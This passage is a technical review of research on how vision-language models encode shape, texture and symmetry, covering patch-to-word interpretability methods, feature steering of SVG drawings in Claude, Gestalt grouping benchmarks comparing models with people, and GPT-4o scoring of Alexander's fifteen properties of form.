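Some of the randomly chosen examples involve texture. One patch was closest to captions about swirling grass, white swirls on an aeroplane and a cat's frizzy tail, which describe a similar texture on different objects. Another patch matched captions about polka dots and blue stripes. Dots and stripes are different patterns, so the patch may have matched printed cloth in general.

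The context can also add details that don't belong to the patch. The closest captions for one patch include a square table, a white tablecloth and a wooden table, so they share the table but not its properties. In another experiment, GPT-4o rewrote captions to bring them closer to a patch. A caption about a "peaked" building with a peaked roof had a cosine similarity of 0.415 to the patch, and the rewrite, "grand arched beige building", had 0.463. The rewrite may describe the building better, or the shape word may have contributed little to the score. Krojer and colleagues judged that the context improved on the single word in 64% of 50 examples and was misleading in 8%, but they did not score shape words separately.

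The exact words also vary between training runs. When the researchers retrained a connector from a different random start, on average only 2.5 of the five nearest words stayed the same, although the replacements had similar meanings. Replacing "building" with "facade" hardly matters, but replacing "striped" with "chequered" would describe a different pattern.

### Finding shape words when looking for them

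Two later studies searched for words of a given kind instead of taking whichever word ranked first. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, ranked the output vocabulary at each patch, as LogitLens does, but compared each word only with its competitors. If "round" ranks 40th in the vocabulary, "oval" 30th, "square" 900th and "rectangular" 2,000th, then "round" ranks above two of its three competitors and scores 2/3. A small classifier combined these scores from all layers to predict whether the word applied to the object.

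Shape was slightly harder to recover than colour or material. The table shows the chance that the classifier ranks a correct case above an incorrect one, where guessing would give 0.5.

| Model | Colour | Material | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.87 |

A word such as "round" can therefore rank far below the top five and still outrank the other shape words. But the score may partly reflect what the object is. Plates are usually round, so a patch that matches "plate" could favour "round" even if it doesn't represent the plate's outline. Testing square plates would help to separate the effect of the object's shape from the effect of its identity.

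Veikherman and colleagues also estimate that in 84% of LLaVA's errors and 70% of Qwen's, the patches contained evidence for both the object and the correct property. When they increased attention to the object's region, 25% of these errors disappeared, compared with 12% of the errors for which they found no such evidence.

*iLens* (Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) translates an image patch into words by running the patch's vector through the model's remaining layers. It blocks attention to every other position, so the resulting words can depend only on that vector. The researchers tested the method on CLEVR's scenes of simple solids. The table shows how often the right word was among the top ten for at least one of an object's patches, as a percentage averaged over layers.

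| Model | Shape, EmbeddingLens | Shape, LogitLens | Shape, iLens | Colour, LogitLens | Colour, iLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.7 | 28.8 | 77.6 | 14.6 | 59.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 15.3 | 30.7 | 77.5 | 24.5 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.8 | 27.0 | 72.7 | 21.0 | 66.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 9.1 | 21.7 | 49.3 | 22.4 | 83.0 |
| Show-o2-7B | 10.1 | 12.5 | 78.4 | 11.0 | 88.8 |

With iLens, shape words were easier to recover than colour words in the three Qwen models and harder in the other two. But CLEVR has only three shapes, so a ten-word list that always included "cube", "sphere" and "cylinder" would score 100% without distinguishing them. These words are also the names of the objects in CLEVR, so the result may not extend to a word such as "oval" that describes an object with another name.

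Unlike Krojer and colleagues, Banayeeanzade and colleagues also changed the patches. They calculated the gradient g, which shows how the log-odds S of a word in the answer respond to small changes in the patch's vector. They then changed the vector by

Δh = (S* − S) g / ‖g‖²

where S* is the desired value. This is the shortest step that would reach S* if the response were exactly linear. To raise a word's probability from 20% to 99%, for example, the log-odds must rise from about −1.4 to 4.6. If g is (3, 0), the step is 6 × (3, 0) / 9, or (2, 0).

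The researchers used such steps to suppress the original word for a CLEVR object and promote another, then let the model run normally. They averaged the increase in how often the new word came first and the decrease in how often the old one did. This average reached about 50 percentage points in OmniGen2, compared with less than 10 for the best alternative method. Changing a patch's vector can thus change the word a model uses for an object. But the step follows the direction that promotes the new word most, which may not be the direction in which the model stores shape.

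### Faces and dogs drawn in text

A language model can also process a drawing without an image encoder. SVG describes a picture as text, for instance a circle with a given centre, radius and colour, and ASCII art builds a picture from keyboard characters. Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, examined both in several Claude models using sparse autoencoders trained on a middle layer. They had Claude draw smiling faces and removed all comments that could identify the parts.

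In Claude Haiku 3.5, one feature responded to the eyes in an SVG face, to the @ signs used as eyes in an ASCII face, and to sentences about eyes in several languages. This comes close to a shared vocabulary, but the model received both the drawings and the sentences as text, so the study doesn't show whether the feature would respond to eyes in a photograph.

The feature depended on the preceding text. An @ by itself did not activate it. In the ASCII face, the two @ signs had to come after an underscore and slashes for the top of the head, and the SVG face needed a circle for the head. When the researchers moved the eyes above everything else, the feature stopped activating, even though the rest of the face followed.

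Claude processes the code in order, so its activation at the eyes can't depend on a head that comes later. SVG also paints shapes in the order of the code, so a filled yellow head that comes after the eyes covers them in the finished picture. Drawings in which the reordered shapes don't overlap are a cleaner test.

Tarng and colleagues also reordered two drawings of dogs, using features from a Claude Sonnet 4.5 base model:

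- They moved one eye of the first dog above the torso in the code. The eye feature responded less to that eye but still responded to the other eye and the pupils. It also responded somewhat to the ears and nose.
- They moved the curves for the first dog's mouth and tail away from the eyes. The feature for mouths then responded most strongly to the dog's red collar.
- In the second dog, which a person had drawn, the nose came before the eyes and activated no nose feature. Once the researchers moved it after the eyes, a nose feature responded.

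These tests suggest that the features respond both to a shape's form and to what is likely to come next in a drawing of an animal. The head's outline may matter because it encloses the eyes, or only because it makes a face likely. Researchers could test this by moving the two small circles outside the head while keeping the order of the code. If the eye feature responded just as strongly, enclosure would have little effect on its response.

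The researchers also found a feature for soft or fluffy texture that responded to the wings of a pelican drawn in SVG. The feature may depend on the model identifying a bird, because simple shapes don't have to show feathers.

### Turning a smile into a frown

Tarng and colleagues tested whether features affect what a model draws. They gave the Sonnet 4.5 base model the code for a smiling face, asked for a similar picture, and strengthened or weakened one feature while the model wrote. They chose features that responded to ordinary sentences about smiles, eyes or cats.

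The mouth in the original code runs from (30, 60) to (70, 60) and bends towards a control point at (50, 80). SVG measures height downwards from the top. Halfway along such a curve, the height is

y = ¼ × 60 + ½ × 80 + ¼ × 60 = 70

so the middle of the mouth is 10 units below its ends, which makes a smile. With the control point at a height of 60, the mouth would be straight. At 40, its middle would be 10 units above the ends, which makes a frown.

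Steering a "say smile" feature in the negative direction produced a frown, and steering it about half as strongly produced a straight mouth. Steering the same feature also turned an ASCII smile into a frown. Strengthening a "say cat" feature added ears, whiskers and a muzzle, and strengthening a "say wrinkles" feature added wrinkles. The drawings kept the style of the original.

This intervention links a feature found through words to the geometry of a drawing. The feature promotes the word "smile", and the model can turn that meaning into suitable coordinates, so the feature isn't a curve detector. A feature for curvature should also bend a drawn road or jug handle, which the researchers did not test. They report that features that promote a word steered the drawings better than features that respond to a concept in the input.

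Anthropic's team asks readers to treat the results as preliminary, like experiments that a colleague describes at a lab meeting. The study presents selected examples, mostly of concrete things such as eyes and cats, and reports no success rates. It also does not investigate how the model gets from the code to these features.

### Symmetry and spacing as relations

Neither Krojer and colleagues nor Tarng and colleagues tested symmetry or regular repetition. Both depend on how parts relate to each other, so a word for a single patch or shape can leave them out.

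A patch's vector may still include information about other parts of the picture, since 16% of the related words in LatentLens described something outside the box. Fan and colleagues found some evidence that relations need more processing than object names. When they trained LLaVA without attention between visual tokens, its score on general questions stayed at 58.7, but its score on finding the object a phrase describes fell from 54.0 to 37.2.

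The test with matched pictures of symmetrical and lopsided vases would also work with LatentLens if its captions included both "symmetrical vase" and "lopsided vase". The test would use the vectors for "vase", because only these can combine the adjective with the object.

Symmetry is easier to control in SVG because it is a relation between coordinates. The smiling face has its midline at x = 50, so a reflection sends x to 100 − x, swapping the eyes, at 35 and 65, and the ends of the mouth, at 30 and 70. Moving the right eye to 72 breaks the symmetry by changing only one number. A symmetry feature could not respond before the second eye, because until then the model has processed only one eye's position.

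Regular spacing can be tested in the same way. Bands on a vase at heights of 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80 are evenly spaced, and moving the middle one to 44 makes them uneven. A feature that responds to sentences about evenly spaced stripes should then respond less to the later bands. Researchers would also need to put the same numbers in a list of prices. If the feature responded just as strongly to the prices, it would represent evenly spaced numbers rather than a repeated pattern in a drawing.

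## What models answer when asked about grouping and form

Researchers can also test a model without looking inside it, by asking it about pictures and comparing its answers with people's. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) compared 45 models with people on four grouping tasks. Most models named silhouettes more accurately than people did, but few matched the average person's pattern of mistakes. *Beautimeter* (Jiang, 2024) had GPT-4o score pictures on fifteen properties of form, including boundaries and local symmetries. Those scores cover many more of the words for form than the grouping tasks do, but they may all reflect one overall impression of a picture.

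### Four tasks with answers from people

Gestalt psychology studies how people organise the parts of an image into wholes. Athreya and Malladi chose two of its principles: similarity, the grouping of things that look alike, and closure, the completion of incomplete shapes. They took pictures and human data from earlier studies and built four tasks:

- name the object in a black silhouette, from a list of 16 (80 pictures)
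- pick the odd one out of three coloured marks (120 sets)
- pick the odd one out of three photographed objects (500 sets)
- count the colours in a scatterplot (40 plots)

The researchers tested 15 vision encoders, seven open VLMs with up to 8 billion parameters, and 23 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The VLMs and closed models answered a fixed question in text. Encoders can't answer questions, so the researchers used their vectors instead. For the odd-one-out tasks, they encoded the three items separately, found the most similar pair, and counted the remaining item as the answer. For silhouettes and counting, they fitted simple readouts on a separate set of pictures.

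Behavioural agreement is the share of pictures on which a model gives the human answer:

B = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[rᵢ = hᵢ]

Here rᵢ is the model's answer to picture i, hᵢ is the human answer, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For silhouettes, the human answer is the most common one among ten observers, which is sometimes wrong. For the odd-one-out tasks, the human choice defines the right answer. Counting has no individual human answers, so its score is ordinary accuracy. The researchers compared it with a published limit of 6 to 12 colours that people can tell apart at a glance, and no family of models showed the same limit.

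### Equal accuracy with different mistakes

Error consistency measures how far a model and a person get the same pictures right and wrong. It is Cohen's kappa (κ), the chance-corrected agreement that Krojer and colleagues used to check GPT-5's judgments, applied here to whether each answer is correct. Suppose a person names eight of ten silhouettes correctly and misses the last two. One model misses the same two and another misses the first two, so both are 80% accurate. If errors were unrelated, a model and the person would be expected to be both right or both wrong on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 of the pictures. The first model matches the person on all ten, so its κ is 1. The second matches on six, so its κ is (0.6 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = −0.25. The measure ignores what the wrong answers were, so a person who calls a cat a dog and a model that calls it a truck count as consistent.

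Athreya and Malladi compared each model with all ten observers as a group, using the share of observers who were right on each picture. Of the 45 models, 34 beat the observers' average accuracy of 71.9%. Only four of these reached 0.489, the average κ between two observers: Claude Opus 4.6 (0.589), GPT-5.4 (0.536), GPT-5.5 (0.510) and GPT-5.4 Pro (0.493). Accuracy predicted κ poorly. For example, SigLIP was more accurate than CLIP (83.8% vs. 75.0%) but had a lower κ (0.365 vs. 0.453).

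The contrast between 34 and four is less stark than it looks. With only 80 pictures, the 95% confidence interval for at least 20 of the 34 models includes the human average. People also differ. Comparing each observer with the other nine gave κ values from 0.313 to 0.616, and 31 of the 34 models fall within that range. Most of the accurate models therefore make less typical mistakes than the average observer, but their mistakes are no less typical than those of some of the ten observers.

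The silhouettes are also an odd test of closure, because a filled silhouette has an unbroken outline and leaves nothing to complete. The black fill shows which side of the outline is the object, so a model doesn't have to assign the boundary either. BEiT, which favours convex figures in Arnold and Gröbner's tests, was right on only 36% of the silhouettes. None of the four tasks involves symmetry.

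*GestaltBench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing closure, using pictures of words with missing strokes, animals reduced to sparse black and white patches, and words hidden in scenes. Eleven VLMs recognised an average of 18.7% of the targets, compared with 66.4% for seven people on a sample of the pictures. On ordinary animal photographs, the models averaged 78.4%. But every picture came with the same open-ended prompt, and a correct description of the visible scene earned no credit, so some of the failures may be cases in which a model described only the obvious content.

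### Why small open models fail at the odd one out

The table gives the range of behavioural agreement in each group of models. For the odd-one-out tasks, the guessing score is what a model would get by always choosing the same position.

| Task | Guessing | Encoders | Open VLMs | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes | 6% | 34–79% | 41–76% | 61–87% |
| Colour odd one out | 35% | 37–70% | 31–45% | 31–77% |
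| Object odd one out | 39% | 30–50% | 32–39% | 31–56% |
| Counting colours | – | 28–93% | 13–50% | 0–75% |

The open VLMs can name a shape, but they struggle when they have to compare three items and report a position. Athreya and Malladi conclude that little of the grouping in the encoders reaches these models' answers. This holds for the odd-one-out tasks, where several of the models gave nearly the same number every time, but not for silhouettes. LLaVA-1.5 had a κ of 0.452 on silhouettes, almost the same as CLIP's, but scored 35% on the colour task, where CLIP scored 51%.

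The encoders' task was easier, though. Each item was a separate image, so the task didn't involve finding items in a larger picture, linking them to numbers or interpreting a question. For counting, the encoders' readouts had also been trained on similar scatterplots. The encoders in the study differ from those in the VLMs, too. LLaVA-1.5, for instance, contains a larger version of CLIP than the one Athreya and Malladi tested.

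The closed models' results show that answering in text is not an obstacle in itself. Even GPT-5 Nano, the smallest of OpenAI's models in the study, beat every encoder on both odd-one-out tasks. Related models still differed widely on the colour task, where GPT-5.4 scored 45% and GPT-5.4 Pro 77%, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 75% and its successor, Gemini 3.5 Flash, 32%. Athreya and Malladi attribute such differences to training, but how long each model reasoned before answering could matter as much, and the study doesn't separate the two.

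### Where the information gets lost

For a cleaner comparison, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, tested four frozen encoders both on their own and joined to the language model Vicuna. In the matching tasks, one image has a marked point and the other has four candidate points. The direct readout, which uses the encoder alone, chooses the candidate whose patch vector is most similar to that of the marked point. For art style, it compares correlations between patch features, because these correlations describe texture regardless of position.

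| Task (chance) | Encoder | Direct readout | VLM's answer | VLM's answer to a blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same point in another view or light (25%) | DINOv2 | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| | CLIP | 53.2% | 18.1% | 24.5% |
| Same part of another object (25%) | DINOv2 | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| | CLIP | 38.4% | 29.7% | 29.8% |
| Same art style (50%) | DINOv2 | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |
| | CLIP | 76.1% | 53.8% | 43.9% |

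Fu and colleagues then looked for the cause. The direct readout generally still worked on the visual tokens inside the language model, so the information had survived. Adding up to ten trainable vectors to the prompt helped only slightly. Training the language model on 5,000 examples of a task usually helped more than training the same number of parameters in the encoder or the connector. Fu and colleagues conclude that the language model is the bottleneck.

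This argument has two weaknesses. First, the direct readout receives the locations of the marked points, while the VLM has to find them. Second, the VLMs favoured certain answer letters whatever the image showed, and training the language model reduced that bias. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the reduced bias rather than from better use of the image.

*Seen but Unsaid* (Zhang, 2026) addressed both problems. The model had to find which of four shapes in a second image matched a marked shape in the first. With arbitrary closed curves, Qwen3-VL-8B was right 41% of the time. A readout with access to the shapes' locations scored 100%, but this is weak evidence because the matching shapes were exact copies. A fairer probe, limited to the position from which the model answers, scored 64%. After correcting for the model's preference for certain answer letters, the gap between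 the probe and the model was still 21 points.

For shapes with familiar names, Qwen could name the marked shape and find the letter of a named shape. Its accuracy on these two steps implies about 82% on the whole task, but it scored 63%. A missing word doesn't explain this 19-point gap, since the shapes had familiar names. When Zhang removed or amplified the signal that the probe had used, accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points, so the model wasn't using that signal to choose its answer.

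With photographs, information about the match was lost earlier, between the visual tokens and the answer position. When Qwen had to match parts of different objects, a readout from the marked regions scored 16 points higher than the probe at the answer position. Training only the 16 or 32 attention heads most involved in comparing the two images, about 0.02% of a model's parameters, raised accuracy by 25 to 28 points.

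This makes comparison a plausible weak point in the odd-one-out tasks too. But Zhang's models encode the two images separately, whereas Athreya and Malladi put all three items in one picture, so the encoder itself can start comparing them. Probing the open VLMs' tokens for those pictures would show where the loss occurs.

A similar gap appears in how models perceive surfaces. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) found that VLMs judge the slant of a textured surface poorly, although a probe on the vision tokens of Qwen2.5-VL-3B accounted for 83% of the variation in physical slant. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) divides counting error into a vision error and a language error. A probe predicts whether each patch contains a black stone on a game board, and the sum of its predictions is the "hidden number". If there are 60 stones, the hidden number is 59 and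 the model answers 50, then the vision error is 1 and the language error is 9.

A model can also fail because of how a question is worded. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) describes a model that had to say whether objects were open, empty or wet. When asked "What state is this in?", it gave answers such as "California" and was right 0.1% of the time. Athreya and Malladi asked clearer questions, but they used only one wording per task.

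Encoders do not always contain more information than VLMs' answers show. In the same study, the VLM was right at least 93% of the time on five concepts for which simple probes reached at most 67%. Three of these concepts describe a small part of a person, such as the hair, and averaging over the whole person may have diluted the evidence. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) found that information about objects and their usual colours became harder for linear probes to read in the encoders of two VLMs, then easier again after the connector. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025), Takishita, Gala and colleagues reduced the context available in CLIP's patch features and found that the language model could largely make up for it. Even if the language model is the most likely cause of wrong answers in the small open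 VLMs, it probably does not cause all of them.

### Alexander's fifteen properties

Christopher Alexander was an architect who believed that places and objects people experience as "alive" share fifteen geometric properties. He set them out in *The Nature of Order* (2002–2005). Five are close to the properties of form that researchers look for inside vision models:

| Property | Meaning | Related property of form |
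|---|---|---|
| Thick boundaries | Edges with a width of their own, such as a broad window frame | Boundaries |
| Positive space | Gaps between things have definite shapes instead of being leftovers | Figure and ground |
| Local symmetries | Many small parts are symmetric, whether or not the whole is | Symmetry |
| Alternating repetition | Two kinds of element take turns, such as columns and openings | Repetition |
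| Echoes | Parts share a family resemblance, such as similar angles | Self-similarity |

The other ten are levels of scale, strong centres, good shape, deep interlock and ambiguity, contrast, gradients, roughness, the void, simplicity and inner calm, and not-separateness.

The matches in the table are loose. The banded vase has a boundary wherever it meets the tabletop, but it would need something like a broad painted rim to have a thick boundary. Positive space concerns the shape of the background, while figure-ground organisation concerns which of two regions an edge belongs to. A property such as not-separateness, the sense that a thing belongs to its surroundings, has no obvious measurement in pixels.

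### The Beautimeter prompt and Alexander's choices

Jiang gives GPT-4o two pictures and asks "which is more beautiful or has a higher degree of beauty" according to Alexander's properties. Jiang then asks for scores out of 15, with each property worth between 0 and 1, and tells the model not to elaborate. The prompt doesn't list or define the properties, so GPT-4o has to rely on what it learned about them in training.

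Jiang tested this on 46 pairs of buildings, streets, paintings and other objects from Alexander's book. The published totals match Alexander's preference in 41 pairs, or 89%. They measure agreement with one man rather than a sample of people, and GPT's training data may have included his book. Alexander's preferred picture was always on the left, so a model that always scored the left-hand picture higher would have agreed with him on every pair. Jiang doesn't report swapping the pictures.

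Alexander did survey other people about a few pairs. In 1992 he showed 110 architecture students a slum house in Bangkok and a postmodern octagonal tower, and asked which had more life. The house got 89 votes and the tower none. GPT's total was also higher for the house, at 13 against 9 for the tower, but this is only one pair, and the students' lopsided vote suggests it is an easy test.

### Fifteen scores or one impression

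That pair is also the only one for which Jiang's paper gives all fifteen scores, and the house scored higher on every property. Its highest score, 0.96 against 0.40, was for the void, which in Alexander's theory means a calm, empty centre. This is surprising because Jiang praises the house for its "rich interplay of scales and textures". The difference was smallest for local symmetries, 0.80 against 0.70.

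One explanation is that GPT forms an overall impression and adjusts every score to fit. If G is the impression and uₖ is whatever is specific to property k, each score is

sₖ = G + uₖ

and, if the specific parts are unrelated and vary equally, the correlation between any two properties across many pictures is

Var(G) / [Var(G) + Var(u)]

If the overall impression has four times the variance of each score's specific part, every pair of properties has a correlation of 0.8, and the fifteen scores contain little more information than their total. The prompt encourages this because the verdict on beauty comes before any scores. But high correlations wouldn't prove that the impression drives the scores. Alexander thought that the properties support one another, so good buildings might really have most of them.

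Later work hasn't resolved the ambiguity. Boys Smith and Salingaros (2025), in *AI Judging Architecture for Well-Being*, gave ChatGPT written descriptions of the fifteen properties and had it compare two designs each for a department store, a stadium and a viaduct. In a separate evaluation, ChatGPT compared the designs using ten words for emotions, such as "calmness" and "comfort". With both sets of criteria, it favoured the designs that the British public had preferred in polls. It also chose those designs when asked a single question about which was more friendly.

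Boys Smith and Salingaros, who call their study a proof of concept, take this agreement as support for a link between geometry and emotion. But a model that rated only overall friendliness would give the same three answers, and random guessing would match all three polls one time in eight.

In *Living Structure + AI*, Jiang (2026) used the scores to evaluate four campus rooms before and after renovation. In one classroom, a long bare wall gained panels, mouldings and 24 framed pictures. The Beautimeter score roughly doubled across the four rooms. This provides little evidence about the individual properties, because the renovations added boundaries, repetition and smaller scales together and followed the same theory that supplies the scoring criteria.

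A second measure, the L-score, also rose. It multiplies the number of parts in a design by the number of levels in their hierarchy, so 20 parts on three levels score 60. Jiang accepts that agreement between the two scores shows internal consistency but doesn't independently validate them, because both come from Alexander's theory. He also warns that large models inherit stylistic biases from their training data. Such biases could affect a finding he cites from thousands of images, that pre-industrial styles scored higher on average than modernist ones. The model could be responding to a familiar style, or to its reputation, instead of to the geometry.

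### Changing one property at a time

Drawn façades would allow a stricter test, because a program can alter one property without changing the rest of the drawing. It could widen the window frames to thicken the boundaries, or move each window's central bar to one side to break the local symmetries.

Alternation is harder to separate from symmetry, because rearranging wide (W) and narrow (N) windows to change how they alternate can also change how many groups of neighbouring windows are symmetric. The rows WNWN and WWNN differ in alternation, but each contains two symmetric groups, WNW and NWN in the first row and WW and NN in the second.

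Let Δⱼₖ be the change in the score for property k after an edit to property j. A useful measure of selectivity is

Δⱼⱼ − average of Δⱼₖ over the other 14 properties

If wider frames raise the boundaries score by 0.3 and leave the others unchanged, the selectivity is 0.3. If they instead raise all fifteen scores by 0.02, the selectivity is 0. The total rises by 0.3 in both cases, so Beautimeter's totals can't distinguish them.

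Researchers should show each pair in both orders and ask about each property in a separate conversation, with a plain definition and no mention of beauty or Alexander. Including both traditional and modern façades would help rule out a preference for one style. The edits should go in both directions. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) found that many models keep their answer to a classic visual illusion even after an edit reverses the correct one, and a model that has learned to associate old façades with high scores could likewise keep its answer after an edit.

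Even a selective score would rely on words someone else chose, as does picking from a fixed list of texture words. Researchers could therefore ask the model to describe how the two façades differ before they name any property. If it mentions thicker frames when the edit thickened them and off-centre bars when the edit moved them, it has come up with suitable descriptors on its own.
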